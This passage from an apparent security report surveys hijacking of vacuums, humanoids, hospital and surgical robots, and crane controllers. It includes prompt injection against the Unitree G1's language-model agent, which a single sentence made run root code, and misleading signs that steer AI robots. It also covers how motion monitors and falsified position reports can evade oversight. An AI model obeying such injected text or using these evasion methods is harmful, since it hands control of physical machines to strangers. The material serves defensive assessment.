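tokay0 then monitored one Amazon region for 24 hours. He counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices, or 44 percent, gave a reply connected with the command feature. Published accounts disagree about what prompted the replies. Tom's Hardware and Rogerson describe a "command probe", which suggests that he sent something to strangers' vacuums, while Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) describes him only observing their communication with the cloud. All agree that he did not hijack them. He ran commands only on vacuums he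 had bought, and Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) puts their number at two.

The 674,000 figure is therefore based on the inference that any vacuum that gave the same reply as a tested one would also have run the same commands. This is plausible, because the reply came from the feature that tokay0 exploited, but some models may have replied and then refused a command. On the other hand, the count omits every vacuum that was offline that day or connected to another region. It also covers a whole day, so it isn't the number of robots an intruder could have reached at one moment. The "millions" in the title of CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) is an extrapolation from these figures.

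CyberInsider adds that another Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter cloud permissions. These permissions limit what a certificate's holder may send, so they would have stopped an intruder from using that vacuum as a starting point. They would not have protected it from commands sent with a looser certificate taken from another vacuum, if its software accepted them. tokay0 thought it especially hard to find out how many vacuums had the loose certificates, but an intruder needed only one, so owners could be at risk even if few vacuums had them.

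SharkNinja took much longer than DJI. tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and the company acknowledged his report on 12 March. On 27 April it told him that the report was under review, and on 3 July it promised to finish by 10 July. He published his findings on 13 July, after that date had passed, but withheld the working attack code. He dates the fix to 20 July, 141 days after his report. SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware the next day that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability". Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) gives a delay of more than six months, which doesn't fit these dates.

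No public evidence suggests that criminals used the flaw. The flaw had no CVE when tokay0 published his findings, and he said SharkNinja had questioned whether it needed one.

A maker can look for copied certificates in its own records. Amazon Web Services' *Device certificate shared* describes an audit that reports when several connections use the same certificate at once, and rates this as critical. The audit could catch an intruder who connects while the original vacuum is online. An intruder who first switched the original off might escape it, so the maker would still need to restrict each certificate to one robot.

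### The cloud takeover of the Unitree G1

A similar failure matters more on Unitree's G1 than on a vacuum cleaner, because the G1 has arms and can do more than carry a camera around a house. In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao presented a way to take over any G1 connected to the internet. They gave the talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. Xiao Xuangan works at Darknavy, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai.

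Their attack combined a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service with a weakness in the G1's built-in AI agent, a language model that turns what people say or type into actions. The team found a single sentence that made the agent run their code with root access. Using both weaknesses, they could get root access to the robot over the internet, watch its live video and control its speaker.

The team also unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled on cheaper versions of the G1. To do this, they had to decode heavily obfuscated programs and change the checks that blocked these movements. A skilled intruder could do the same on a hijacked G1.

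The word "any" describes how the attack works, and Qu and colleagues don't say how many G1s it could reach. Their summary of the talk describes the results but not the check that the cloud service lacked. In one place, the summary extends the claim from the G1 to every internet-connected Unitree robot. The claim about the G1 is safer to rely on, because a flaw in a shared service can work differently on models with different software.

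Modern Robotics reports that a Unitree cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in account without checking who owned the robot. Getting the key this way was a step in the Bluetooth attack called UniBLEed. Unitree added an ownership check in July 2026. It is unclear whether this is the flaw the team exploited in 2025.

### Robots at work in restaurants and hospitals

Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company, makes the BellaBot, which carries food in restaurants, and other robots that clean floors or deliver goods inside buildings. In August 2025 a researcher who calls herself BobDaHacker found that Pudu's management service checked whether a user had a valid login but not whether the user owned the robot. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (2025), she explains that any logged-in user could list the robots at any shop, read their job history,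 change their settings and send them on new errands. One request could return job histories for up to 20,000 shops.

These commands are higher-level than steering. A customer who calls a BellaBot to a table names a destination, and the robot finds its own way there. A hijacker using this service would need no video link or driving skill, but could order only the kinds of errand Pudu had built in.

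BobDaHacker imagines an intruder using FlashBot, a delivery robot that has arms and can ride lifts, to take confidential papers from an office and bring them to the back door. The missing check would have let a stranger send the robot on an errand, but it is less clear whether the service offered a command for picking up loose papers from a desk. Her post includes screenshots of requests to the service, but she doesn't describe sending a robot anywhere.

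Briefly's *Chinese Pudu robots found open to hijacking*, a summary of The Register's coverage, puts Pudu's fleet at more than 100,000 robots in over 1,000 cities, but nobody has published a count of how many were online and open to strangers during those weeks.

She reported the problem on 12 August, received no answer, and wrote to more than 50 staff addresses on 21 August. She then contacted large customers, including Skylark, which runs more than 7,000 restaurants in Japan. Pudu replied within 48 hours and fixed the service two days later. On 3 September, after meeting Pudu's staff, she withdrew her accusation that the company had acted only because she had told its clients, though the accusation remains in the title of her post. According to her correction, the first emails had never reached the right people, and the company began work as soon as it saw the report. Pudu has since set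 up an address for security reports.

An older case involved Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines, meals and linen in American hospitals and can open doors and call lifts by radio. Each hospital has its own control server, which passes orders to the robots in that building. The *JekyllBot:5 Vulnerability Report* (2022), by the security firm Cynerio, describes five flaws in this server. Cynerio's researchers came across the server while investigating odd network traffic from a lift.

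The worst flaw, scored 9.8, let anyone who could reach the server command the robots without logging in. An intruder could drive them, change their speed, send them into lifts and open their medicine drawers. Two more flaws, each scored 8.2, came from missing authorisation checks. One of them let a stranger create an administrator account and lock out the hospital's own staff. Much of the security checking ran in the user's web browser, where an intruder could bypass it, and the server did not repeat the checks.

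The hospital where Cynerio found the flaws had kept its server off the internet, so an intruder would first have had to get onto the hospital's network. But the researchers found several other hospitals, in the United States and elsewhere, whose servers anyone could reach from outside, and concluded that they could control those hospitals' robots from their own laboratory. According to HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, every version of the server before 24 had the flaws. Thousands of TUGs worked in hundreds of hospitals, but an intruder would have had to find and enter each hospital's server separately.

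### One mistake and one repair

Separate servers limited what an intruder could reach, but they also slowed the repair. Aethon had to patch the fleet at each hospital, and at some it had to replace firmware and update the robots' operating system. Where it knew robots were open to the internet, it changed the hospital's firewall to block outsiders until the patch was ready.

The maker can correct permissions on a central service once for everybody. SharkNinja and DJI closed their gaps without asking owners to install anything, and Pudu needed only days to fix its own once the right people had seen the report. Such a correction also protects owners who never hear of the problem, as Unitree's withdrawal of the Go1 key did. Yarbo's update, by contrast, could reach only robots that were online.

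The same arrangement leaves the owner dependent on the maker. During the 141 days before SharkNinja's fix, an owner could disconnect the vacuum but could not correct the permissions, and no setting in the app would have shown the problem. DJI's first patch shows that a central service may consist of many servers, and that a company can wrongly believe it has repaired them all. An assessor should therefore repeat the two-robot test after an announced fix, and in each region where the fleet operates.

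Correcting the permissions also does not undo what an intruder did earlier. On a Shark, somebody with root access could have copied the Wi-Fi password, which would still work after 20 July unless the owner changed it. They could also have left behind a remote tunnel that works without the broker. SharkNinja's repair stopped new intruders from entering this way, but somebody would have to examine each robot to find out whether an earlier intruder had left anything behind.

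## Checking what a stranger nearby can do

A robot with no hidden tunnel and well-separated cloud accounts may still accept commands from a stranger in the next room. This matters even to an assessor concerned only with distant intruders, because a few minutes within radio range can be enough to install a remote tunnel that the intruder can then use from anywhere. A distant intruder may also reach the robot through a nearby laptop or another robot that they have already hijacked.

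### Why a new robot accepts messages from strangers

Most robots have no keyboard, so the owner of a new one types the Wi-Fi details into a phone app, which sends them through the Bluetooth setup interface. The robot has no record of an owner yet, so it has to accept a message from an unfamiliar phone. Many robots keep the interface running afterwards in case the owner buys a new router. Three checks should guard the interface.

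The first is a key unique to each robot, so that a key extracted from one is useless on the rest.

The second is proof of ownership, since having the key doesn't prove that the sender owns the robot. The robot could require the user to press a button on its body or enter a code printed inside the battery compartment. The maker's cloud could also confirm that the user's account is registered to that robot.

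The third is to treat typed text as data and never as a command. A Wi-Fi name can contain almost any character, and the robot's software often has to pass it to the operating system as part of a longer command. If a program pastes the name directly into the command, the operating system may run part of the name as a further instruction, which programmers call command injection. A safe program passes the name separately from the command, so the operating system doesn't treat any of it as an instruction.

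An assessor can test whether a robot checks ownership by trying to change its Wi-Fi settings from a phone and an account that have never been linked to it. The robot should reject the change. To find out whether robots share a key, the assessor has to compare two robots or search the app's code.

### UniPwn

Unitree's robots failed all three checks. On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre, who had found the Go1's tunnel, published UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth setup interface of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), these models share firmware, which is why one attack could work on all four.

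IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains the failures. The robots encrypted their setup messages with fleet-wide keys, which Makris had already posted online in July. A sender could pass as an authorised user just by encrypting one fixed word with those keys. The robot then placed the Wi-Fi name and password in a command that it ran with root access, so a stranger could make it run their own instructions by putting them in either field.

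The researchers' published proof of concept only restarted the robot. Makris said a real attacker could install a program that sent out data and blocked new firmware without the owner noticing. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), which also credits Konstantin Severov with the discovery, lists tests on Go2 firmware from 1.0.19 to 1.1.8 and G1 firmware from 1.30 to 1.4.4. It lists no tests on the B2 or H1, so the claim about those two models is based mainly on the firmware they share with the others.

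The severity scores again understate the danger. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* lists four catalogue entries, scored 8.2, 7.3, 5.0 and 4.7. The two lowest scores are for the authentication flaws, which let a stranger reach the other two flaws. The 7.3 score rests on the assumptions that an attacker needs a login and cannot disable the robot. But AHA! itself calls the login requirement "somewhat misleading", and a forced restart disables the robot for a while. Without those two assumptions, the standard formula gives 8.8.

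Long before they published, the researchers wrote to Unitree on 14 May 2025 by email and through its public code repository. On 20 July Unitree indicated that a fix might take years, and it stopped replying that month. The researchers also tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police in England, who were testing a Go2, but got no answer.

Nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the vulnerability. During those weeks anyone could read how the attack worked, and owners had no update that would stop it. Mayoral-Vilches advised them to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch Bluetooth off, but said they would have to hack the robot to really secure it.

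### UniBLEed

By the time security researcher Olivier Laflamme studied the education version of the G1 in 2026, Unitree had given each robot its own key. A nearby phone could still request that key without pairing, but the robot sent it encrypted so that only Unitree's servers could decrypt it. The owner's app forwarded the encrypted key to the company's cloud and received a usable one.

This design is reasonable if the server checks that the person asking owns the robot, but this cloud service gave keys to any logged-in account, so the unique key offered almost no protection. Paganini reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) that even a free account was enough. If Anna and Ben had owned G1s instead of vacuum cleaners, Ben could have collected the encrypted key of Anna's robot through the wall and had Unitree's server decrypt it.

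Laflamme still needed flaws in the robot to get from the key to root access. With the key, he could change the Wi-Fi settings. The robot mishandled an overlong password and copied part of it into a settings file as an instruction, which made the robot join a network he controlled. He then used a buffer overflow. The setup program reserved a fixed amount of memory for incoming text but did not check the text's length, so longer text overwrote adjacent memory. To aim the overflow, he first needed the program's location in memory, which he got through a separate flaw in the robot's AI chat service.

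Laflamme named the attack UniBLEed and published it on 27 August 2026. It took about three months of work and gave him root access to the computer that runs Unitree's closed motion program, which is more useful to a hijacker than the developer computer. He warned that an intruder could turn off collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

Unitree responded very differently from the year before. It added the ownership check in July, about two months after Laflamme's report, and paid him $5,000 for the two sets of flaws. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), an intruder using the cloud now needs an account registered to the target robot or must already have its key. Someone who collected keys before July might therefore still get in, as might a former employee whose account Unitree still links to the robot.

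INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attack as needing no credentials. That was true in practice before July, because anybody could open a free account, but it no longer describes the complete route. The flaws on the robot itself were separate, and on 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm a firmware fix. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this himself, according to Modern Robotics. The cloud check is therefore the better-supported barrier for now.

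It is also unclear how many models had the problem. Paganini refers to any G1 within Bluetooth range, but the INCIBE entry lists only the education version, with firmware up to 1.5.2. The Hacker News notes that Unitree treats the G1 and G1 EDU as separate models.

### Strangers on the same network

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network as the robot, such as a guest or a distant intruder who has broken into an office computer, may not need Bluetooth. The programs inside a robot exchange messages, and designers often leave these unprotected because they expect only the robot's own software to send them.

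Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) describes a message through which any device on the network could give the Go2 a program to run with root access. Laflamme and a fellow researcher found it two days after their Go2 arrived, helped by an enthusiasts' community that had already broken into that firmware version. They could also tie their program to a button on the handheld controller, so that it ran again whenever somebody pressed the button.

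When Unitree asked the researchers to try newer firmware, the attack failed because that version hid the messages. The same day, they found another way in by altering ready-made actions stored in the owner's phone app. To use this method, a stranger would first have to tamper with the phone, or perhaps persuade the owner to load an altered action. Unitree has since tightened its review of the programs that users upload to its marketplace.

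Unitree told the researchers that firmware 1.1.13, from February 2026, contained patches. However, education models will probably keep the open messages, because their buyers want to program the robot at that level. Robotics engineer Lin Yipei similarly says in Qiao (2025), *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, that robot makers often leave developer interfaces on to make debugging easier, whereas carmakers normally turn them off before sale. A university laboratory may therefore have the least protected version of a robot.

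Another Go2 flaw appeared in October 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) gives it a severity of 9.4 and lists five affected firmware versions, from 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. An attacker needs no login, but the user has to do something ordinary that triggers the attack. OffSeq's table of affected software leaves the fixed version blank, but an AI-generated recommendation below it names 1.1.11.5, so owners should confirm the version with Unitree.

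Other makers have made the same mistakes. On Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, anyone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch through its cameras and steer it. Modern Robotics reported in December 2026 that no fix was available.

The Danish company Universal Robots makes arms that work beside people in factories. Its controller software accepted text from the network and passed it to the operating system unchecked, so a stranger could take over the controller without logging in. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and version 5.25.1 of the software fixes it. An intruder could use the flaw only if the owner had switched on a remote-control service and left it reachable. The arms normally sit behind a firewall, which blocks most connections from the internet but not those from an infected computer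 in the same factory. When the company published its advisory in May 2026, nobody had reported an attack using the flaw.

An assessor can check for this kind of entry by connecting an ordinary laptop to the robot's network and listing the services that answer without a login. The assessor then repeats the check from the guest and office networks, because a documented firewall rule may not actually separate them from the robot's network.

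### Spoken commands

A stranger can also break into a robot through its built-in AI assistant. The sentence that Qu and colleagues used to make the G1's assistant run their code works whether spoken or typed.

The failure resembles command injection but is harder to repair. A program can always treat a Wi-Fi name as data, because it is never meant to be an instruction, but an assistant can't treat all speech that way because its job is to follow spoken instructions. Instead, the robot can check who is speaking, and its designers can prevent the assistant from running system programs at all. If the assistant can only choose from a list of safe movements, a stranger may be able to make the robot wave but can't use the assistant to gain root access.

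At the 2025 GEEKCon hacking competition in Shanghai, Qu's team hijacked a humanoid robot by voice, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. The hijacked robot then used short-range radio to take over a second robot, which was not connected to any network, within minutes.

In a demonstration for the Chinese news service Yicai, Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. The demonstration is good evidence of how quickly a prepared attacker can act, but not that speech alone was enough. Qiao's account doesn't mention a spoken command, and the team also had attacks over Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi and the handheld controller's radio. According to heise online's *39C3*, the team made a robot punch a test dummy at a later talk when it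 heard a codeword. They had already modified that robot's firmware, so the codeword only triggered a movement they had installed.

Robots that use AI to interpret camera images can also mistake written text for instructions. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes research by Alvaro Cardenas, Cihang Xie and colleagues in which misleading text in the surroundings changed the decisions of autonomous systems. An attacker could put up a sign and leave. Influencing a robot's decisions gives an attacker much less control than root access, but it requires no radio, password or conventional software flaw.

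An assessor can test the assistant by having someone whose voice it has never heard give an order that only the owner should be able to give. If the robot obeys, anyone within earshot can command it, and so can a voice from a loudspeaker or video call in the room.

### How far a hijack could spread

The researchers who found UniPwn and UniBLEed call both attacks wormable, meaning that one hijacked robot could hijack others without human help. An owner can't infer from this how many robots an attack would hijack.

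Direct evidence of robot-to-robot spread is limited. The UniPwn researchers described it, but their published demonstration only restarted a robot. Laflamme tested UniBLEed's spread on two robots in one room. The Shanghai demonstration also involved a single jump between robots. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) describes UniBLEed as passing from each G1 to the next "and so on indefinitely", which goes far beyond what any of these tests showed.

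A simple model borrowed from the study of infectious disease helps to judge such claims:

*new infections per hijacked robot = robots met in radio range × vulnerable share × success rate*

"Robots met" is the number of other robots, of any make, that come within range of the hijacked one before somebody stops it. The vulnerable share is the fraction of these that have the flaw and would accept the attack. The success rate is the fraction of vulnerable robots that the hijacked one takes over. An outbreak grows at first if the result is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

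Nobody has published measurements of these inputs. The values in the first three numeric columns below are assumptions, chosen to represent a period when no fix exists.

| Place | Robots met (assumed) | Vulnerable share (assumed) | Success rate (assumed) | New infections per hijacked robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.1 | 80% | 80% | 0.064 |
| Laboratory | 5 | 60% | 80% | 2.4 |
| Warehouse | 40 | 90% | 80% | 28.8 |

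The home figure assumes that one hijacked robot in ten has another robot within range, perhaps in a neighbouring flat. If an intruder hijacked 100 home robots separately, the infection would spread to only about seven more, either directly or through other newly infected robots. This spread would make homes dangerous only if such robots were far more common.

In the laboratory, the hijacked robot meets five others, three of them vulnerable, and takes over 2.4 on average. The spread then stops because at most one vulnerable robot is left. The warehouse figure represents a large fleet of one model, all within range of each other. The first robot would take over about 29 of the 36 vulnerable ones, and the newly hijacked robots could try the rest. Each robot can be hijacked only once, so the spread would eventually stop there too.

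The success rate is the weakest assumption. If Laflamme made one attempt and it worked, the true rate could still be as low as 5 percent at the usual level of statistical confidence. At 5 percent, the laboratory figure falls to 0.15 and the outbreak dies out, but the warehouse figure is still 1.8, so the danger to a dense fleet of identical robots depends less on this guess. At the original 80 percent, an owner could leave no more than one vulnerable robot within range if the figure is to fall below 1.

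Walking robots can also encounter more robots by moving around. AHA! imagines an attacker who hijacks a robot during a hostage situation or a bomb disposal and walks it towards others. In a warehouse, a robot could wander from one hall to the next without attracting much attention, but people would probably be quicker to notice one that left a private house. Somebody would usually have to transport a hijacked robot for it to reach another site, for example after a repair or a trade fair.

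UniPwn was better suited to spreading than UniBLEed. Its fleet-wide keys worked without the internet, so a hijacked robot could attack the next one on its own. UniBLEed needed a separate key for each new robot, and Unitree's servers had to unlock it, so the company could have interrupted an outbreak by shutting down that service. Since July, the ownership check has blocked the version of the attack that Laflamme demonstrated, because a hijacked robot can no longer get the key to another owner's robot from the cloud. The check gives less protection to a fleet registered to a single account, since an intruder who stole that login could get all the keys.

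A single jump from one robot to another may be more useful to a distant intruder than a long chain of jumps. An owner might keep ten robots offline for safety and connect an eleventh to the internet for remote support. An intruder who hijacks the connected robot can use its Bluetooth radio to reach the other ten, the same route used to reach the offline robot in Shanghai. An assessor should therefore count an offline robot as isolated only if its Bluetooth is also off or no internet-connected device with Bluetooth comes within range.

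## Checking the live link between operator and robot

An owner can close every entry point described so far and still lose control of the robot while driving it. An intruder may wait until a legitimate operator has logged in, then interfere with the messages between operator and robot. To do this, the intruder must be within range of a handheld controller's radio, be on the same Wi-Fi network, or have access to a machine that forwards the data.

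### What protects a running session

Suppose an operator steers an inspection robot from a tablet. The tablet sends speed commands several times a second, and the robot returns video. Unless the link is encrypted, an eavesdropper can watch the video and learn where the robot is going.

Encryption alone doesn't stop people from changing messages. With some common methods, changing one bit of the encrypted text changes the same bit of the command, so an intruder who knows the message format can alter a speed without being able to read it. Message authentication prevents this by having the tablet use a secret key to compute a short code from each message and attach it. The robot repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ, so someone without the key can't alter or invent a command.

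The stranger can still record a genuine command and send it again later, which engineers call a replay attack, because the command's authentication code remains correct. To prevent this, the tablet numbers its messages and the robot rejects any message whose number isn't higher than the last one. The authentication code has to cover the number too, or the stranger could put a new number on an old message.

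Cryptography cannot guarantee that a radio message arrives. An intruder can jam the link, flood it with useless data or hold messages back, and the robot can only detect the problem and respond safely. Sequence numbers reveal missing messages, but if the intruder delays every message by the same half second, the numbers still arrive in order. To detect the delay, the robot has to check the time each message was sent against a clock.

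Exclusive control, which Spot enforces with its lease, stops a second person with a valid login from inserting commands among the first operator's. It also protects an intruder who has taken control, so the first operator needs a warning and a way to take the robot back.

An assessor can test each protection on a robot they own, moving slowly in a clear space:

| Attack | Protection | Test |
|---|---|---|
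| Listening | Encryption | Record the traffic and look for readable commands or video |
| Altering or inventing commands | Message authentication | Send a recorded command with a small change; the robot should ignore it |
| Replaying | Authenticated sequence numbers | Send an old command again unchanged; the robot should ignore it |
| Delaying or dropping | A time limit on old commands | Interrupt the link; the robot should stop safely |
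| Joining as a second operator | Exclusive control | Connect another controller during a session; the robot should refuse its commands |
| Locking out the first operator | A protected handover and a stop that works without the link | Hand over control, then try to regain it from the first controller |

### The Raven II experiments

The founding experiments on these attacks used the Raven II, a surgical research robot with two arms that each move in seven ways. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, connected a surgeon's console to the robot through a network hub at the University of Washington and attached a third computer to act as the intruder. Twenty engineering students used the robot's arms to move three rubber blocks from the left side of a pegboard to the right, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons.

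In most of the tests, every message from the console went through the intruding computer, which could drop, delay or change it. The console sent about 1,000 messages a second. When the computer dropped 55 percent of them at random, the students could still operate the robot, but grasping became difficult. At 90 percent, the robot was almost unusable. Dropping messages in groups of 100 in a row did more harm, and the robot's movements were jerky even when the computer dropped only a fifth of the groups.

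Bonaci and colleagues published times for three students, who needed 33 to 65 seconds to do the task without interference and 72 to 745 seconds with random delays. The paper reports a fivefold average increase, but these times give an increase of nearly sevenfold.

The students probably struggled because of lost commands as well as delay. The computer gave each message its own random delay, so later messages could overtake earlier ones, and the Raven ignored any that arrived out of order. If the delays were spread evenly between 100 and 500 milliseconds, a rough calculation suggests that only about 6 percent of commands would have arrived before any later one, and the robot would have ignored the rest.

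A recent experiment also suggests that an intruder who only slows a link may achieve very little. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), three operators used a robot to steer a guidewire, the thin wire that doctors push through blood vessels. In the slowest network condition, commands took a median of 392 milliseconds to arrive and video took 523. The operators' median time was 107 seconds, compared with 126 seconds on the local set-up. Across all conditions, they reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts, and a robot malfunction caused the one failure. Three operators are too few to show that delay is harmless, and practice may have made them faster.

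Bonaci and colleagues also changed the commands themselves, altering the direction and size of movements, making the grippers open when the student wanted them closed, and inverting both arms completely. The five students whose ratings they report all finished the task, and adjusted within about a second and a half even to complete inversion. One of them seems not to have noticed the attack. A random mixture of changes caused more trouble, including dropped blocks and emergency stops. The students knew an attack might come, so an unsuspecting surgeon could react more slowly.

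The takeover required much less work than these disruptions. The intruding computer read one message to get the current sequence number, then sent a false message with a higher one. The robot's software treated the gap as ordinary packet loss and accepted the false message. It then rejected the surgeon's real messages as out of date. The Raven used sequence numbers to keep out old commands, but it had no authentication to check who sent them.

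The intruder could also exploit the robot's automatic safety stop. One false message commanding too large or too fast a movement triggered the stop, and repeating the message prevented anyone from restarting the robot.

The team then measured how encryption affected processor load and memory use on a desktop computer placed between the console and the robot. Processor load did not rise noticeably, and memory use grew by about 3 megabytes, whether the key had 128, 192 or 256 bits. They gave no figure for added delay. They doubted that encrypting all the video would be practical, and proposed that any robot operated over a public network should at least authenticate every message. Their doubt about video is out of date, since WebRTC, which carries the G1's live sessions, always encrypts it.

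The Washington engineers were also developing what Medical Design Briefs' *Engineers Reveal Surgical Robot Security Flaws* calls "operator signatures", which would recognise each operator by their way of working. This check might expose a stranger who controls the robot directly, but it would be less useful against someone who changes only an occasional message from the real surgeon.

These experiments are more relevant to surgery now than when the team ran them. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) recounts that a surgeon in New York removed a patient's gallbladder in Strasbourg in 2001 over a leased private line. Recent studies have moved to commercial 5G and fibre networks, which cost less and reach more places but are shared with other users.

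### Interference inside the robot's computer

Bonaci and colleagues set aside attacks on the computers at either end of the link, because they expected staff to guard those computers closely. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, assumed instead that an intruder had already entered a hospital's network and installed a program on the computer that controls a Raven II.

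The program waited until the surgeon pressed the foot pedal that releases the brakes. It then changed the motor commands after the robot's software had checked them for safety but before they reached the motors. The circuit boards that received the commands did not check them again. The arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and in a few cases the jump broke the robot's cables. Encrypting the link would not have prevented this, because the computer would have decrypted the surgeon's messages before the program changed the commands.

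To catch such commands, the team built a mathematical model of the arm. The model predicted how each command would move the motors and joints, and raised an alarm if the tip was about to jump by more than about a millimetre. The calculation took roughly a hundredth of a millisecond, well within the robot's one-millisecond control cycle.

The team compared the model with the Raven's own safety checks in more than 3,000 simulated attacks. When the intruder changed the surgeon's inputs, the model caught 90 percent of the dangerous cases and the robot's own checks caught 53 percent. For changed motor commands, the figures were 99.8 and 81 percent. The model raised false alarms in about 12 percent of harmless cases, compared with 8 and 5 percent for the existing checks. The team reports an average accuracy of 90 percent for the model, which is only slightly better than that of the existing checks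 because the model missed fewer dangerous movements but caused more interruptions.

Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, studied the same robot to find out how small a change a monitor could detect. They added false values to recordings of normal movement, so their work extends the earlier experiments but doesn't replicate a live attack. Their best detector could detect a sudden error of 0.14 millimetres in the reported position of the tool's tip. An error that built up over about a quarter of a second had to reach 1.3 millimetres to be detected, which is more than the 1 millimetre they treat as clinically acceptable.

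Even these results depend on a lenient measure: how often the detector rates an altered stretch of movement as more suspicious than a normal one. A working monitor has to decide when to sound an alarm, and this one would make 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would interrupt the surgeon about 16 times an hour. In Zhang and colleagues' results, none of the three kinds of error they tested had a usable alarm threshold, although their abstract implies that the detector works at an acceptable alarm rate.

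False instructions about where the arm should go were particularly hard to detect. The arm follows such an instruction accurately, so its movement soon matches its orders again and little looks wrong. This limits how well motion monitoring can detect hijacking. A saboteur who makes an arm jerk may set off an alarm, but a hijacker who makes a robot carry a box to the door would use the same movements as its owner.

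An intruder can also leave the commands alone and falsify what the operator sees. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes an attack that changed a robot's position reports while it picked up and placed an object, so the operator's display showed false positions. The reports normally arrive 33 milliseconds apart. In a one-minute test, the attack delayed them by less than 3 milliseconds and none went missing, so the operator had little reason to be suspicious of the timing. The attack changed each report before it reached the networking software, so an encrypted link would have delivered the false reports intact. An operator could check the reports against a camera that doesn't depend on the robot's computer.

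### Radio controllers for cranes

Industrial machines had the same weaknesses outside the laboratory. *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) covers the handheld radios that people use to operate cranes and hoists. The team, from the security company Trend Micro, tested products from seven manufacturers, and all seven accepted replayed commands.

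Car keys and garage-door remotes usually resist replay with a rolling code, a number that changes with every press and that the receiver accepts only once. One of the crane controllers also sent a rolling code, but its receiver never checked it. The team studied two manufacturers' radio messages closely enough to turn one recorded command into any other. An attacker could then make the load go up when the operator pressed the button for down.

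The researchers drove around an area with a 10-kilometre radius and found more than a dozen construction sites that used such controllers. Eight sites let them run tests, and at all eight they could switch a machine back on after its operator had sent an emergency stop. According to Dark Reading's *RF Hacking Research Exposes Danger to Construction Sites* (2019), two of the researchers moved a crane's arm from side to side on a working site in Europe.

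An intruder could also keep a machine from running by recording the emergency stop, which the controllers sent as an ordinary radio message, and repeating it indefinitely. Some makers' controllers send regular signals to prove that they are still in range, and the machine stops accepting commands without them. Andersson and colleagues forged these signals too. A robot that stops when it loses its operator therefore needs to authenticate the signals it uses to check that the operator is still there.

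One manufacturer's receiver could let an intruder lock the operator out completely. If the owner had enabled pairing, the receiver accepted a new controller for four minutes after every start, without anyone having to touch the machine. Once an intruder had paired a controller, the receiver ignored the original one until a technician restored it. Pairing was switched off on the units the team bought.

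Someone attacking by radio doesn't have to stay nearby. The researchers built a battery-powered radio tool smaller than a credit card, and pointed out that an intruder could hide such a device on a site and control it through the mobile network. Planting it would take one short visit or a drone. Even without a hidden device, the researchers could pick up a controller's signals from a car 300 metres away, according to TrendAI's *Attacks Against Industrial Machines via Vulnerable Radio Remote Controllers*, a summary of the same research. Amplifiers and professional antennas could extend the range to several kilometres.

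Repairs are slow because the receiver usually sits at the top of the machine, where a technician has to open its case and connect a cable. TrendAI reports that some controllers had been in service for more than 15 years. One manufacturer released corrected firmware in October 2020, but owners still had to install it.

### The Unitree G1's handheld radio

Six years after the crane tests, a humanoid robot was shown to have a similar weakness. In December 2025, Qu and colleagues, whose attack through Unitree's cloud is described above, also presented a way to hijack a G1 through its handheld controller's radio. This attack does not use the Bluetooth setup interface, so closing that interface does not prevent it.

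The controller uses LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio technology. According to heise online, the team found no encryption and only very weak authentication. The robot accepted commands from any transmitter that used the right two-byte sync word, a setting that mainly separates one group of LoRa radios from another. Two bytes allow only 65,536 values, so a program can try them all. In a recorded demonstration, the researchers steered a G1 they had never touched, without knowing its pairing password.

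The demonstration showed control through the handset's ordinary functions, not root access. It also doesn't establish the attack's range, or what happens when the owner's controller and the intruder's transmit at the same time.

Unitree replied that it could fix this flaw only in its next generation of hardware. If that is right, every G1 with the current radio will have the flaw permanently. The company could address the Bluetooth and cloud flaws with software. An owner who doesn't use the handset could ask Unitree whether the robot can run with its receiver disconnected.

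The same team found a different weakness in the G1's internet connections. The password for remote access was often easy to work out from the robot's serial number, heise online reports. Encryption and authentication offer little protection if a stranger can get the password by reading the label on the robot.

### A second operator on the Vision 60

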